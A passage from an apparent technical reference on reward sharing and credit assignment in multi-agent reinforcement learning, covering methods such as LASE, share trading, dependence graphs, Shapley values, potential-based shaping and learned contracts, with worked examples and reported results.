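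Suppose there are two agents, and agent 1 expects a return of 6 if agent 2 cleans and 2 if it does not. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will clean with probability 1/4, then B is 3. When agent 2 cleans, it receives (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 75% of agent 1's reward at that step. Otherwise, it receives nothing.

LASE predicts another agent's action by first estimating what that agent sees. One network converts agent i's observation into an estimate of agent j's observation, and another predicts the action agent i would take if it saw this. LASE requires access to the other agents' actions but not their private rewards.

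Oddly, the formula gives less for expected help than for surprising help. If agent 1 had been 90% sure that agent 2 would clean, B would be 5.6 and the gift only 10%. In a game with two actions, the share for a helpful action is one minus its predicted probability, so the reward for cooperating falls to zero as cooperation becomes certain.

This may be why LASE agents did not always cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 1.2 and the cooperator −0.2. With these payoffs, Kong and colleagues' simplified equations settle at a cooperation probability of about 0.83. The trained agents reached about 0.93, while selfish learners ended up defecting.

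Another limitation is that a gift is a share of what the giver earns at that step, so in Cleanup, an agent that cleans gets nothing for it at a step when nobody eats an apple. LIO avoids this because the rewards its agents give don't come out of the giver's current reward.

Kong and colleagues trained groups of four in three further games:

- In a stag hunt, where large prey takes at least two hunters, LASE came close to the maximum total of 20. It did better than agents trained on the group's total, which tended to put off hunting because a successful hunter leaves the game and misses later rewards.
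- In a snow-clearing game, where removing a snowdrift costs one agent 4 and gives everyone 6, it came close to the maximum of 120.
- In Cleanup, it collected more than selfish learners, inequity-averse agents and LIO, but less than agents trained on the group's total.

LASE agents in Cleanup had an equality score of 0.802, compared with 0.496 for agents trained on the total reward. But in the run that Kong and colleagues show in detail, one of the four LASE agents did all the cleaning and ate no apples. Equality in apples cannot exceed 0.75 when one agent in four eats none, so the 0.802 probably counts gifts as income. Since the cleaner got no apples, the score shows a fairer division only if the gifts are worth something to the agents' owners and are not just training signals.

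A LASE agent's gifts depended on how the other agents behaved. When it played with three scripted agents, it gave more to the one that always cleaned than to the one that only looked for apples. With three selfish learners, it induced one of them to clean while it collected apples. In the same position, an agent trained on the group's total reward did all the cleaning and earned nothing, although the group collected about as much as it did with the LASE agent.

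Kong and colleagues also replaced the predictions of other agents' actions with equal probabilities. Returns dropped only slightly, but the agents gave away more of their reward. In the two-player game Coins, for example, they gave away 34% instead of 22%. The predictions seem to make gifts more selective without adding much cooperation.

Tisch's second method, BRIBE, uses a similar estimate before anyone acts. Agent i picks the action by agent j that it estimates would benefit it most, and offers a reward based on how much better that action is for agent i than the average action. Agent j discovers the offer only if it happens to take that action and receives the reward. In the game with the trapped agent, only the trapped agent made large offers, and it stopped making them once it was free. BRIBE learned this game faster and more consistently than LToS and PERC.

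BRIBE's payments are newly created reward, which can cause runaway inflation. If agents counted the payments they received when estimating an action's value, larger payments would raise the estimates, and higher estimates would raise the payments. Tisch prevents this by calculating offers from the original rewards only.

### Trading shares of future rewards

In the schemes so far, each agent decides alone what to give at each step. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) lets agents trade lasting claims on each other's rewards, as on a stock market. Each agent starts with 100% of its own reward. Each action includes an offer to swap some of these shares for the other agent's, or to swap them back, and a trade takes place only if both agents want it. All shares have the same price, so the scheme is budget-balanced.

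Agents observe current holdings as part of the state, so an agent can learn to cooperate when it owns enough of the other's reward and defect otherwise. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with shares in lots of 50%, there are 36 states: four combinations of previous moves, three levels of ownership and three possible outcomes of the last trade. With lots of 10%, there are 132 states.

Kölle and colleagues compared several rules in this game, with the same payoffs as in Yang and colleagues' version:

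| Rule | Total reward per round after training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Always share equally | −2 |
| Share equally in a round if both agree in that round | −4 |
| Trade shares in lots of 50% | −2 |
| Trade shares in lots of 10% | −2 |

Agreeing on reward sharing anew each round fails because an agent can refuse to share in the same round it defects. It then gets 0 against a cooperator, instead of the −1.5 it would get if they shared. With lasting shares, an agent cannot back out alone, because selling them back requires the other agent's consent.

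The agents first drifted towards mutual defection and only slowly reached cooperation through trading. When they traded in lots of 10%, each ended up with about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's. This is more sharing than necessary, since cooperation is already the best choice when each agent gives away a third of its reward.

The experiments in Cleanup are less informative about state-dependence, because the agents set their shares only once, at the start of each episode. Each agent proposes a fraction of its own reward to keep, and the higher fraction applies to both. Two agents learned to divide the work between cleaning and eating, with a total reward of about 11, but Kölle and colleagues were unsure whether this level was stable. Agents with fixed equal shares and LIO agents also divided the work, although learning looked less steady with LIO than with equal shares. With three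 agents, share trading led one agent to become a cleaner, while LIO produced no clear strategy.

### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | What sets the weights or payments | What an agent must observe | Budget-balanced | Example of a measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | A policy in each agent, trained for the group's total | Neighbours' observations, shares, rewards and slopes | Yes | 0.58 red lights per junction instead of 0.78 without sharing |
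| LIO | A network in each agent, trained for the giver's own return | Others' actions, plus their policies or enough data to estimate them | No | Total near 9 in Escape Room, where selfish learners fell below 0 |
| LASE | A formula based on the giver's learned estimates | Others' actions | Yes | About 93% cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where selfish learners defect |
| Share trading | Trades that both agents accept | Current holdings, the last trade and previous moves | Yes | −2 instead of −4 in a prisoner's dilemma |

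LToS is the most natural choice when one designer controls all the agents, because its sharing policies are trained to increase the group's total reward and the agents can freely exchange the information they need. It also has the best results in large groups. LASE needs less information, which makes it easier to use among agents with different owners. But each owner would have to accept that its agent gives reward away by a formula that doesn't account for whether giving benefits the agent. LIO does account for this, but it needs the most information about the other agents.

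None of these studies isolates the benefit of making the weights depend on the state. LToS beat a single fixed share, but not a fixed matrix with a separate entry for each pair of agents. Yang and colleagues did not compare LIO with constant shares, and Kong and colleagues did not compare LASE with constant gifts. Equal sharing also led to cooperation in several simpler problems: Yi and colleagues' corridor game (though more slowly than LToS), Tisch's game, and Kölle and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma and two-agent Cleanup.

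In more recent work, Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with selfish learners and other incentive schemes, but not with a tuned mixing matrix.

A direct test would be to average, over many episodes, the share each LToS agent gives to each neighbour, and then train new agents with these averages as fixed weights, much as Tilbury and Radke trained new agents with weights that earlier ones had learned. If the new agents matched LToS in the traffic grid, its advantage there would come from treating junctions differently from one another, not from responding to rush hour.

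## Mixing weights set by which agents affect each other

In LToS and LIO, agents learn to choose what rewards to give each other. A designer can instead calculate the weights from how the agents affect one another. For each agent, this approach starts with the team reward and removes the rewards that agent could not have influenced. The team's objective stays the same, but each agent learns from a less noisy signal.

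### Dropping rewards that an agent cannot affect

Suppose agent 1 has an option that raises the team's total reward by 1, while agent 3 earns either 0 or 10 by chance. If agent 1 learns from the team reward, it needs 200 episodes with the option and 200 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.5. If its signal leaves out agent 3's rewards and nothing else varies, one episode of each is enough. Leaving them out does not bias what agent 1 learns, because agent 3's average reward is the same whether or not agent 1 takes the option.

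Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, turn this idea into a general rule. They assume that each agent has a local state, and that this state determines which agents can affect what happens to it next. In a grid game, these might be the agents within two squares. The dependence graph has an arrow from each agent to those it can affect, and it changes as the agents move. An agent can also affect another indirectly, along a path of several arrows.

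Let T_ij be the number of steps before an action by agent i can first affect agent j's reward. For the agent's own reward T_ii is 0, and if no chain of influence ever reaches agent j, T_ij is infinite. Agent i then judges its action at step t by

Σ_j Σ_{k ≥ t + T_ij} γ^(k−t) · r_j^k

where r_j^k is agent j's reward at step k.

For example, three agents play for six steps, numbered 0 to 5. Agents 1 and 2 start next to each other, and agent 3 is far away. Agent 2 then walks off and is next to agent 3 at step 3, while agent 1 stays behind alone. Agent 1's action at step 0 can reach agent 3 only through agent 2, so its signal contains these rewards:

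| Reward earned by | Step 0 | Steps 1 to 3 | Steps 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Agent 2 | Dropped | Counts | Counts |
| Agent 3 | Dropped | Dropped | Counts |

If every agent earns 1 point at every step and there is no discounting, agent 1 judges its first action by 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 of the team's 18 points. It judges its action at step 3 by only its own 3 remaining points, although the team has 9 left to earn. Agent 3's reward at step 4 counts toward agent 1's first action but not toward its action at step 3. A mixture whose weights depend only on the current state cannot make this distinction.

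Le and Ta prove that, with the correct graph, the average policy gradient is the same as with the full team reward. The rule therefore changes how fast agents learn without changing their objective, whereas LToS can change which behaviour is best for each agent.

They also bound the number of samples that the agents need to get close to a point where small policy changes bring no improvement. The bound is Γ/n² times the one for the team reward, where Γ is the sum of the expected value of γ^(T_ij) over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. If the agents never interact, Γ is n and the bound shrinks to 1/n of the team-reward bound. A short delay before two agents interact barely lowers the bound, because with γ = 0.99 a delay of four steps still contributes 0.96 to Γ. The theorem therefore gives a much smaller bound only when many agents go a long time without interacting.

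### Estimating the graph

Designers rarely know the graph, so Le and Ta estimate it from experience. They train one network to predict agent i's action from agent i's state alone, and another that also receives agent j's state before and after the action. If adding agent j's states reduces the uncertainty of the prediction by more than 10%, the action has probably affected agent j, and they draw an arrow. In case the graph is wrong, they cut the weight on unconnected agents to 0.05 instead of 0.

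Omitting a necessary arrow from the graph biases the gradient, whereas including an unnecessary one only adds noise. The bound on this bias is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the bound guarantees little unless the graph is almost exactly right.

The main test was a foraging game in which agents can collect a piece of food only if their combined skill level is high enough. In three of the six scenarios, at least two agents had to cooperate but only the most skilled one got the reward. The researchers used two common learners: IPPO, in which each agent estimates future rewards from its own observations, and MAPPO, which uses the full state. The average scores, which leave out the best and worst quarter of the runs, were:

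| Learner | Own reward | Team reward | Learned dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Agents that learned from their own rewards did well in the ordinary scenarios but failed in two of the three scenarios where only one agent received a reward. Agents trained on the team reward struggled most in an ordinary scenario where rewards were rare. Agents trained with the graph did well in both kinds of scenario.

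In simulated StarCraft battles, however, the learned graph did not improve overall on the team reward. Le and Ta expect their estimate to fail where outcomes depend more on the agents' states than on their actions. For instance, an agent that blocks a doorway by standing still might not get an arrow in the graph. Local states can also leave out an agent that is about to come into view.

### Partial reward decoupling

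In *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal with attention weights. Each agent j has a network that predicts its future return from everyone's states and actions. The network learns how much weight, w_ji(s), to put on agent i's action in state s. A weight near zero means agent i's action hardly affects the prediction, so agent i can ignore agent j's reward when the weight is below a threshold. In a softer version, agent i learns from a state-dependent mixture that puts a weight of w_ji(s) on agent j's reward and 1 on its own. This mixture is not budget-balanced, since several agents can put a high weight on the same reward.

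In one test, 24 agents formed three teams of eight and lost reward only for colliding with teammates. The learned weights on other teams' rewards were close to zero, so each agent learned from about 8 rewards instead of 24. If those rewards vary independently, this removes two thirds of the variance. The soft version did best on six of seven tasks and lost on the other to QMIX, a method that combines agents' individual value estimates into one for the team.

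The method's weights depend on the state when a reward arrives rather than the state when the agent acted. If an agent opens a gate for a teammate and then walks away, the teammate's later rewards may get almost no weight. The dependence graph avoids this problem.

Kapoor and colleagues also note that decoupling helps little when most agents affect one another. Cleanup may be such a case, because cleaning the river affects apples that any agent might later eat. Neither they nor Le and Ta tested it.

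### Sharing by contribution

Both methods work best when every agent has its own reward. If the environment provides only a team total, the designer has to work out what each agent contributed.

The difference reward compares the actual result with what would have happened without the agent:

D_i = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a fixed default)

Here G is the team's objective and a is the list of everyone's actions. An early version appears in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* under the name "Wonderful Life". The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so when agent i changes its action, D_i and G change by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

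Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested this on agents that each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the goal of making the set's errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those given the team reward struggled to learn. The best results came from a variant that subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions instead of the result for one default action. Its lead over a simple greedy search widened as the number of agents increased, reaching as much as a factor of twenty with 1,000 agents.

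Difference rewards do not generally add up to the team's total. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does. It imagines that the agents join the team one at a time, and gives each agent the average amount by which its arrival raises the total, over all possible orders. As *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains, it is the only division that treats equal agents equally, gives nothing to agents that make no difference, and adds up to the total. (The uniqueness theorem also requires that the values for two separate tasks add up.)

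For example, a harvester and a cleaner might together collect 10 apples. The cleaner alone would collect none, and the harvester alone would collect 2 if the river is dirty. The harvester adds 2 apples if it arrives first and 10 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The cleaner's is the average of 0 and 8, which is 4.

| River | Harvester alone | Both | Difference rewards (harvester, cleaner) | Shapley values (harvester, cleaner) |
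|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | 2 | 10 | 10 and 8 | 6 and 4 |
| Clean | 8 | 10 | 10 and 2 | 9 and 1 |

The total is 10 in both rows, but the cleaner's Shapley share drops from 40% to 10%. Neither a fixed percentage nor a formula that depends only on the total could produce both divisions.

However, Shapley values can give agents the wrong incentive. Suppose the harvester did some of the cleaning itself when the river was dirty, so that it collected 7 apples alone or 9 with the cleaner's help. The team would lose an apple, but the harvester's Shapley value would rise from 6 to (7 + 9)/2 = 8. Its difference reward would fall from 10 to 9, matching the team's loss. Difference rewards are therefore safer for training, while Shapley values are better suited to dividing a payment after the work is done.

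Computing exact Shapley values also requires the result for every subset of the team, which means 128 subsets for seven agents and more than a million for twenty.

### SHARP and teams of language models

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies these ideas to language models that answer questions together. In its method, SHARP, a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers carry them out with tools such as web search. All of them are copies of one model with different instructions. Each agent's reward is

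0.9 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.9 × (the agent's credit) + 0.1 × (a score for valid tool use)

SHARP finds a worker's credit by hiding that worker's contribution, having the team answer again and subtracting the new score from the original. The credit is 1 if the worker turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

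This is a difference reward, since it only ever removes one worker from the full team, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value. The two differ when workers duplicate each other's work. If two workers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, while the Shapley value would give each half.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue and compared SHARP with MATPO, a similar system in which all agents share one reward for the final answer.

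| Benchmark | What it tests | MATPO (shared reward) | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Combining several facts | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | Assistant tasks with browsing and tools | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | Navigating websites | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | Retrieval and reasoning | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | | 30.81 | 32.56 |

The average gain over a shared reward is 1.75 points, or about 6%. The largest gain, on MuSiQue, amounts to seven or eight of the 200 test questions. The paper's abstract gives larger figures, 23.66% over single-agent systems and 14.05% over multi-agent ones, but these are relative to averages that include untrained systems.

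Calculating credit for every worker roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. Even after training, only 13% of the calls to workers helped and 4% did harm, so most workers got neither positive nor negative credit.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found similarly modest gains with a pair of models, one that reasons and one that writes the answer. The researchers credited the reasoner with the difference between the pair's result and the result the answer writer got alone. With one training algorithm, this beat a shared reward on the MATH500 benchmark for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a much smaller set of problems, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. They could not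 calculate the answer writer's credit this way, because the pair produces no answer without it.

### Replacing a message instead of removing an agent

Hiding an agent's work also changes what later agents read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this can shift an agent's measured credit by an amount that extra runs do not reduce. The shift is the same for every message the agent might have sent, so it doesn't affect which message looks best. But it can distort comparisons between agents, such as SHARP's count of harmful workers.

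The paper's own method, C3, replaces a message with another that the same agent could have written, reruns everything that follows, and compares the results. With four reruns per message, its rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more precise reference, compared with 0.29 for a network trained to predict each message's value.

With outputs limited to 512 tokens, a two-agent team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, compared with 74.5% when both agents shared one score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and different benchmarks, C3 improved on the untrained team by only 2.26 points on average.

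Reruns are exact only if the record contains everything the agents read, which rules out most physical settings. Long chains also require many reruns. Testing four alternatives per agent with four reruns each takes 160 reruns per question for ten agents. Even with that many, rankings of the first agent's messages in a ten-agent chain had a correlation of only 0.01 between two halves of the data, because those messages had little effect on the final answer.

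### The need for an agreed objective

All of these methods take the team's objective as given, so agents with different owners would first have to agree on one. A flawed objective also leads to flawed credit. One of the harmful workers in *Who Deserves the Reward?* had to find out which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. It correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. Without its help, the team named the Democratic-Republicans, a party founded in the 1790s, and that answer scored higher, so SHARP would have penalised the worker for its correct report.

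## How state-dependent mixing changes incentives across states

Le and Ta's dependence graph changes how quickly agents learn but not their objective. Most state-dependent weights change both. An agent that keeps more of its reward in some states than in others has a reason to steer towards those states, even when the group would do better elsewhere.

### Waiting for a larger share

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can collect a reward of 1 now or one step later. Under the sharing rule, it keeps half of its reward in the current state and all of it in the next. Any remainder goes to a partner.

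| Sharing rule | Value to the agent of acting now | Value to the agent of waiting | Choice | Group's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep half in both states | 0.5 | 0.45 | Act now | 1 |
| Keep half now, everything later | 0.5 | 0.9 | Wait | 0.9 |

The state-dependent rule reduces the group's total reward by 10%, although it is budget-balanced in both states. Budget balance guarantees only that sharing itself loses no reward. The agents can still earn less in total because the rule changes how they behave.

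More generally, an agent that keeps a share k now and a larger share k′ after m steps gains by waiting if γ^m · k′ > k. The group then loses a fraction 1 − γ^m of the reward, which can be almost as large as 1 − k/k′. Patient agents cause the biggest losses, because each step of waiting barely reduces the reward's value to them. With γ = 0.99, the agent in the example would wait up to 68 steps to keep everything, and the group would lose nearly half of the reward's value.

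A similar problem arises in Cleanup if the apple rewards go mostly to the agents in the river while it is dirty, and mostly to the apple-eaters once it is clean. The apple-eaters then have a reason to put off eating until the river is clean. The agents in the river earn more while it is dirty, so they have a reason not to finish cleaning it.

LToS can learn to avoid such delays because it trains its weights to raise the group's total reward. LIO's training discourages them only if they hurt the giver, and a fixed, hand-written rule does not adjust to avoid them.

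### When all agents have the same reward

Kwon and colleagues showed that fixed weights cannot give a new goal to a group whose members all have the same loss. State-dependent weights can give such a group a new goal. The following derivation is original to this reference.

Let g be the reward that every agent receives at a given step. Agent i then learns from

F_i = Σ_j A_ji(s) · g = c_i(s) · g

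where c_i(s) is the sum of column i of the mixing matrix in state s. Fixed weights make c_i a constant, so they only rescale g. If the weights vary, agent i maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t · c_i(s_t) · g_t

and reward counts for more in some states than in others. The policy that earns the most g need not score highest on this sum.

Budget balance does not prevent this, because it fixes the total, c_1(s) + … + c_n(s) = n, in every state but lets each c_i(s) vary between states. For example, two robots share a delivery van, and both receive the same reward for each day's deliveries. Robot 1 decides where the van goes. In the north of the city, three quarters of each robot's reward goes to robot 2 and a quarter to robot 1. In the south, the proportions are reversed.

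| District | g | c_1 and c_2 | Robot 1 learns from | Robot 2 learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 5 | 15 |
| South | 8 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 12 | 4 |

Without sharing, the two robots have identical interests and both prefer the north. This rule gives them opposite interests, so robot 1 drives south and the group earns 8 instead of 10.

This is a fault if g measures what the designer wants. But suppose residents in the north complain about the noise, so the designer now wants the van to stay away. The same weights then achieve what the designer wants, which no fixed matrix could do.

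The method has limits, however. Under budget balance, the two mixed rewards always add up to 20 in the north and 16 in the south, so at least one robot prefers the north whatever the weights are. The designer can keep the van out of the north only if that robot has no control over it. Burning reward removes this obstacle. For example, if c_1 and c_2 are both 0.7 in the north and 1 in the south, each robot gets 7 in the north and 8 in the south, so both prefer the south. Even then, weights can only rescale g, so a charging station where the van delivers nothing is worth zero to both robots at any weight.

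When all agents receive the same reward g, state-dependent weights do no harm if actions affect neither later states nor later rewards, because a positive c_i(s) rescales all the options in a state equally. They also do no harm if every column sums to 1, because each agent then learns from exactly g, but sharing then has no effect. When the agents' rewards differ, columns that sum to 1 are not enough to prevent harm. In the waiting example, the agent can still wait when the columns of both matrices sum to 1.

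### Shaping rewards that preserve the equilibria

Designers often add reward to guide a learner through a long task. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong in much the same way as state-dependent sharing. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect this reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

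Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of its normal reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

Σ_t γ^t · [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

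This is a telescoping sum, in which every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. As Bahrpeyma explains, the term for the final state disappears if the designer sets the potential of terminal states to zero. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent's behaviour has no effect on it.

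In the waiting example, let the potential be 5 in the first state, 8 in the second and 0 once the agent has collected its reward. Acting now adds a reward of 0 − 5 = −5. Waiting adds 0.9 · 8 − 5 = 2.2, but the agent loses 8 one step later, which is −7.2 when discounted to the start. The total is again −5, so no choice of potentials can make waiting more attractive. The state-dependent share instead adds 0.45 to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of acting now.

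*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to several agents, each of which may have its own potential. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes agent i's return by −Φ_i(s_0) under every policy it could choose, so its best response stays the same. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

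Other forms of shaping have no such general guarantee. According to a theorem in Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, any state-dependent shaping term that lacks this form may change the equilibria of some game.

The same property prevents potential-based shaping from resolving a social dilemma. If the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect, that stays true whatever the potentials are. Reward sharing can resolve the dilemma because what an agent gains or loses through sharing depends on how it behaves.

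Shaping can help, though, if a game has both good and bad equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a gamble. In the gamble, the two agents each pick an action, and they earn 10 if the actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so is taking the gamble and matching, but mismatching is not.

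| Extra reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| None | Agents match 72% of the time |
| Potentials that are highest for matching | Agents match 100% of the time |
| Potentials that are highest for mismatching | Agents take the safe option |
| Bonuses for mismatching that are not potential-based | Agents mismatch |

Bad potentials led the agents to a worse equilibrium but could not make mismatching stable. The ordinary bonus could make it stable because it added a reward of 30 to an outcome with a penalty of 10.

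Devlin and Kudenko also prove that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect on behaviour as setting the agent's initial value estimate for each state to Φ(s). These initial estimates influence what the agents try first, and so which equilibrium they find, but the agents eventually correct them through experience.

This suggests combining sharing with potentials in games where sharing makes cooperation stable without ruling out defection, as Xu and colleagues' logarithmic altruism does in a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing could create the cooperative equilibrium, and potentials could guide the agents towards it. This would not work in a game with a single move, because potentials would need states that distinguish cooperation from defection.

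Devlin and Kudenko later showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potentials may also change during training. A transition must then use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Some algorithms store past experience and learn from it again. Bahrpeyma warns that if they update only one of the two potentials in a stored transition, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails.

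### TAR² and the limits of the guarantee

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, apply these ideas to teams that receive a single reward R at the end of an episode. A neural network divides R among the time steps and then among the agents, so that agent i's portion at step t is

r_i,t = w_i,t · w_t · R

The weights w_t sum to 1 over the episode, and the weights w_i,t sum to 1 over the agents at each step. If R is 12, a step with a weight of 0.5 receives 6, and an agent with a weight of one third at that step receives 2. The network's weights depend on the final outcome, so the same move can earn more credit in an episode that ended well.

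In simulated battles and Google Research Football, agents trained with TAR² learned faster and performed better than those trained with two earlier methods of dividing rewards. Kapoor and colleagues give a proof that TAR² is consistent with potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policies.

The formula alone does not ensure that an agent prefers the policy that is best for the team. In the theoretical analysis, each agent's reward is the team reward plus its own portions of R. Potential-based terms would add the same amount to every episode from a given starting state, but an agent's portions add up to its share of R, which can depend on its behaviour. Suppose one policy earns the team 10 and gives the agent half of the credit, while another earns 12 and gives it a tenth. The agent scores 10 + 5 = 15 under the first policy and 12 + 1.2 = 13.2 under the second, so it prefers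 the first, which is worse for the team.

This is the same problem as with c_i(s), except that the weights are learned. It disappears if each agent's overall share stays the same whatever the agent does. Bahrpeyma likewise notes that the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover methods that redistribute a reward, and that these methods need their own proof.

### Contracts between agents

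A designer can also change incentives across states deliberately, by choosing which actions earn a reward transfer in each state. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree on such transfers before they play. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward agents will transfer to one another for each combination of state and actions. The transfers always sum to zero. If all agents accept, the contract binds them for the whole game. Otherwise, they play the original game.

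In the prisoner's dilemma from the LIO example, where a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −3, one such contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better in both cases. Selfish players accept the contract because they would otherwise both defect and get −2.

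Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents see the full state and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. In the proof, the proposing agent can offer a contract that punishes every departure from the best joint policy, and the others will accept as long as they do no worse than without it. The proposer receives everything above that level, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. Holmström's theorem does not apply, because the payments can depend on who did what.

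The proposer therefore gets the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could demand a signing fee of almost 1, which would leave the proposer with nearly 0 and the other player with barely more than the −2 it would get anyway. Limiting the transfers would make the result fairer but could also reduce the total.

The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can propose contracts during the game. An agent can then use its own contract to steer the game towards states where it would do well without a further deal, so the next proposer must offer it more. As in the waiting example, the group loses because an agent chooses states to increase its own share.

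Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments used contracts with a single adjustable number. In Cleanup, this was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removes, with the others splitting the cost. In Harvest, it was a fine of up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. Their training method, MOCA, has two phases. The agents first play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each one. With that behavior fixed, they then learn which contracts to propose and accept.

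With groups of two, four and eight agents, MOCA nearly always matched or beat a central controller trained on the total reward in Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game. The controller has to search through every combination of the agents' actions, which may explain why it did worse. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where selfish learners did best because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way. Standard training without the two phases worked in small games but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Agents that could only give each other gifts generally earned less, since nothing committed them to giving.

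The Cleanup contract pays agents for removing waste, not for being in a dirty river, so a cleaner earns no payment by standing idle. The contract would still be risky in a game where agents could put waste back, because they could earn the payment repeatedly by removing the same waste and returning it.

### A principal that learns what to pay

In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), a separate learner called the principal sets the payments. In each state, the principal announces what it will pay for each possible outcome, and the agent then chooses an action. Payments cannot be negative, so the principal can reward the agent but not fine it.

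To make an agent choose a recommended action, the principal looks for the smallest payments that satisfy

expected payment for the recommended action + its future value ≥ expected payment for any other action + that action's future value

Here "future value" covers everything else the agent expects from the action, including later payments, so the principal accounts for the fact that the agent may steer towards states where it will earn more. In the waiting example, the agent gets 0.5 for acting now and 0.9 for waiting, so the principal has to pay at least 0.4 for acting now, which is a lot for a group gain of 0.1. Keeping the share constant would solve the same problem without any payment.

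The learning procedure alternates between finding the agent's best policy under the current payments and the principal's best payments given how the agent responds. Ivanov and colleagues prove that, in a game with T steps, it reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Each round settles at least one more step, working backward from the end of the game. In games without a fixed end, the procedure may never converge.

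The proof assumes exact solutions, and small errors can matter because a payment slightly below the threshold has no effect. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding a small extra payment as a safety margin. In randomly generated decision problems, the principal came within 1% to 2% of its best possible result without this margin.

With several agents, the principal recommends an action to each and gives enough extra reward to make following the recommendation the agent's best choice whatever the others do. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a version of Coins where an agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other agent's colour. The group does best if each agent collects only coins of its own colour.

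The principal achieved the same total reward as fully cooperative agents, and its payments came to just over 30% of that total. New agents trained from scratch under the learned payments did about as well and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme that spent the same proportion of the total reward but paid a constant share in every state. The group earned much less because the scheme paid too much in some states and too little in others. This comparison comes closer than the LToS experiments to isolating the benefit of adapting to the state, although the principal's payments also depend on the agents' actions.

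The comparison matters mainly if payments cost something. A large enough constant share also produces the best behaviour, since the fully cooperative agents in this experiment have a constant share of 100%. If the payments are only training signals, the designer's only reason to keep them small is that a larger share can make credit assignment harder.

### Money as part of the state

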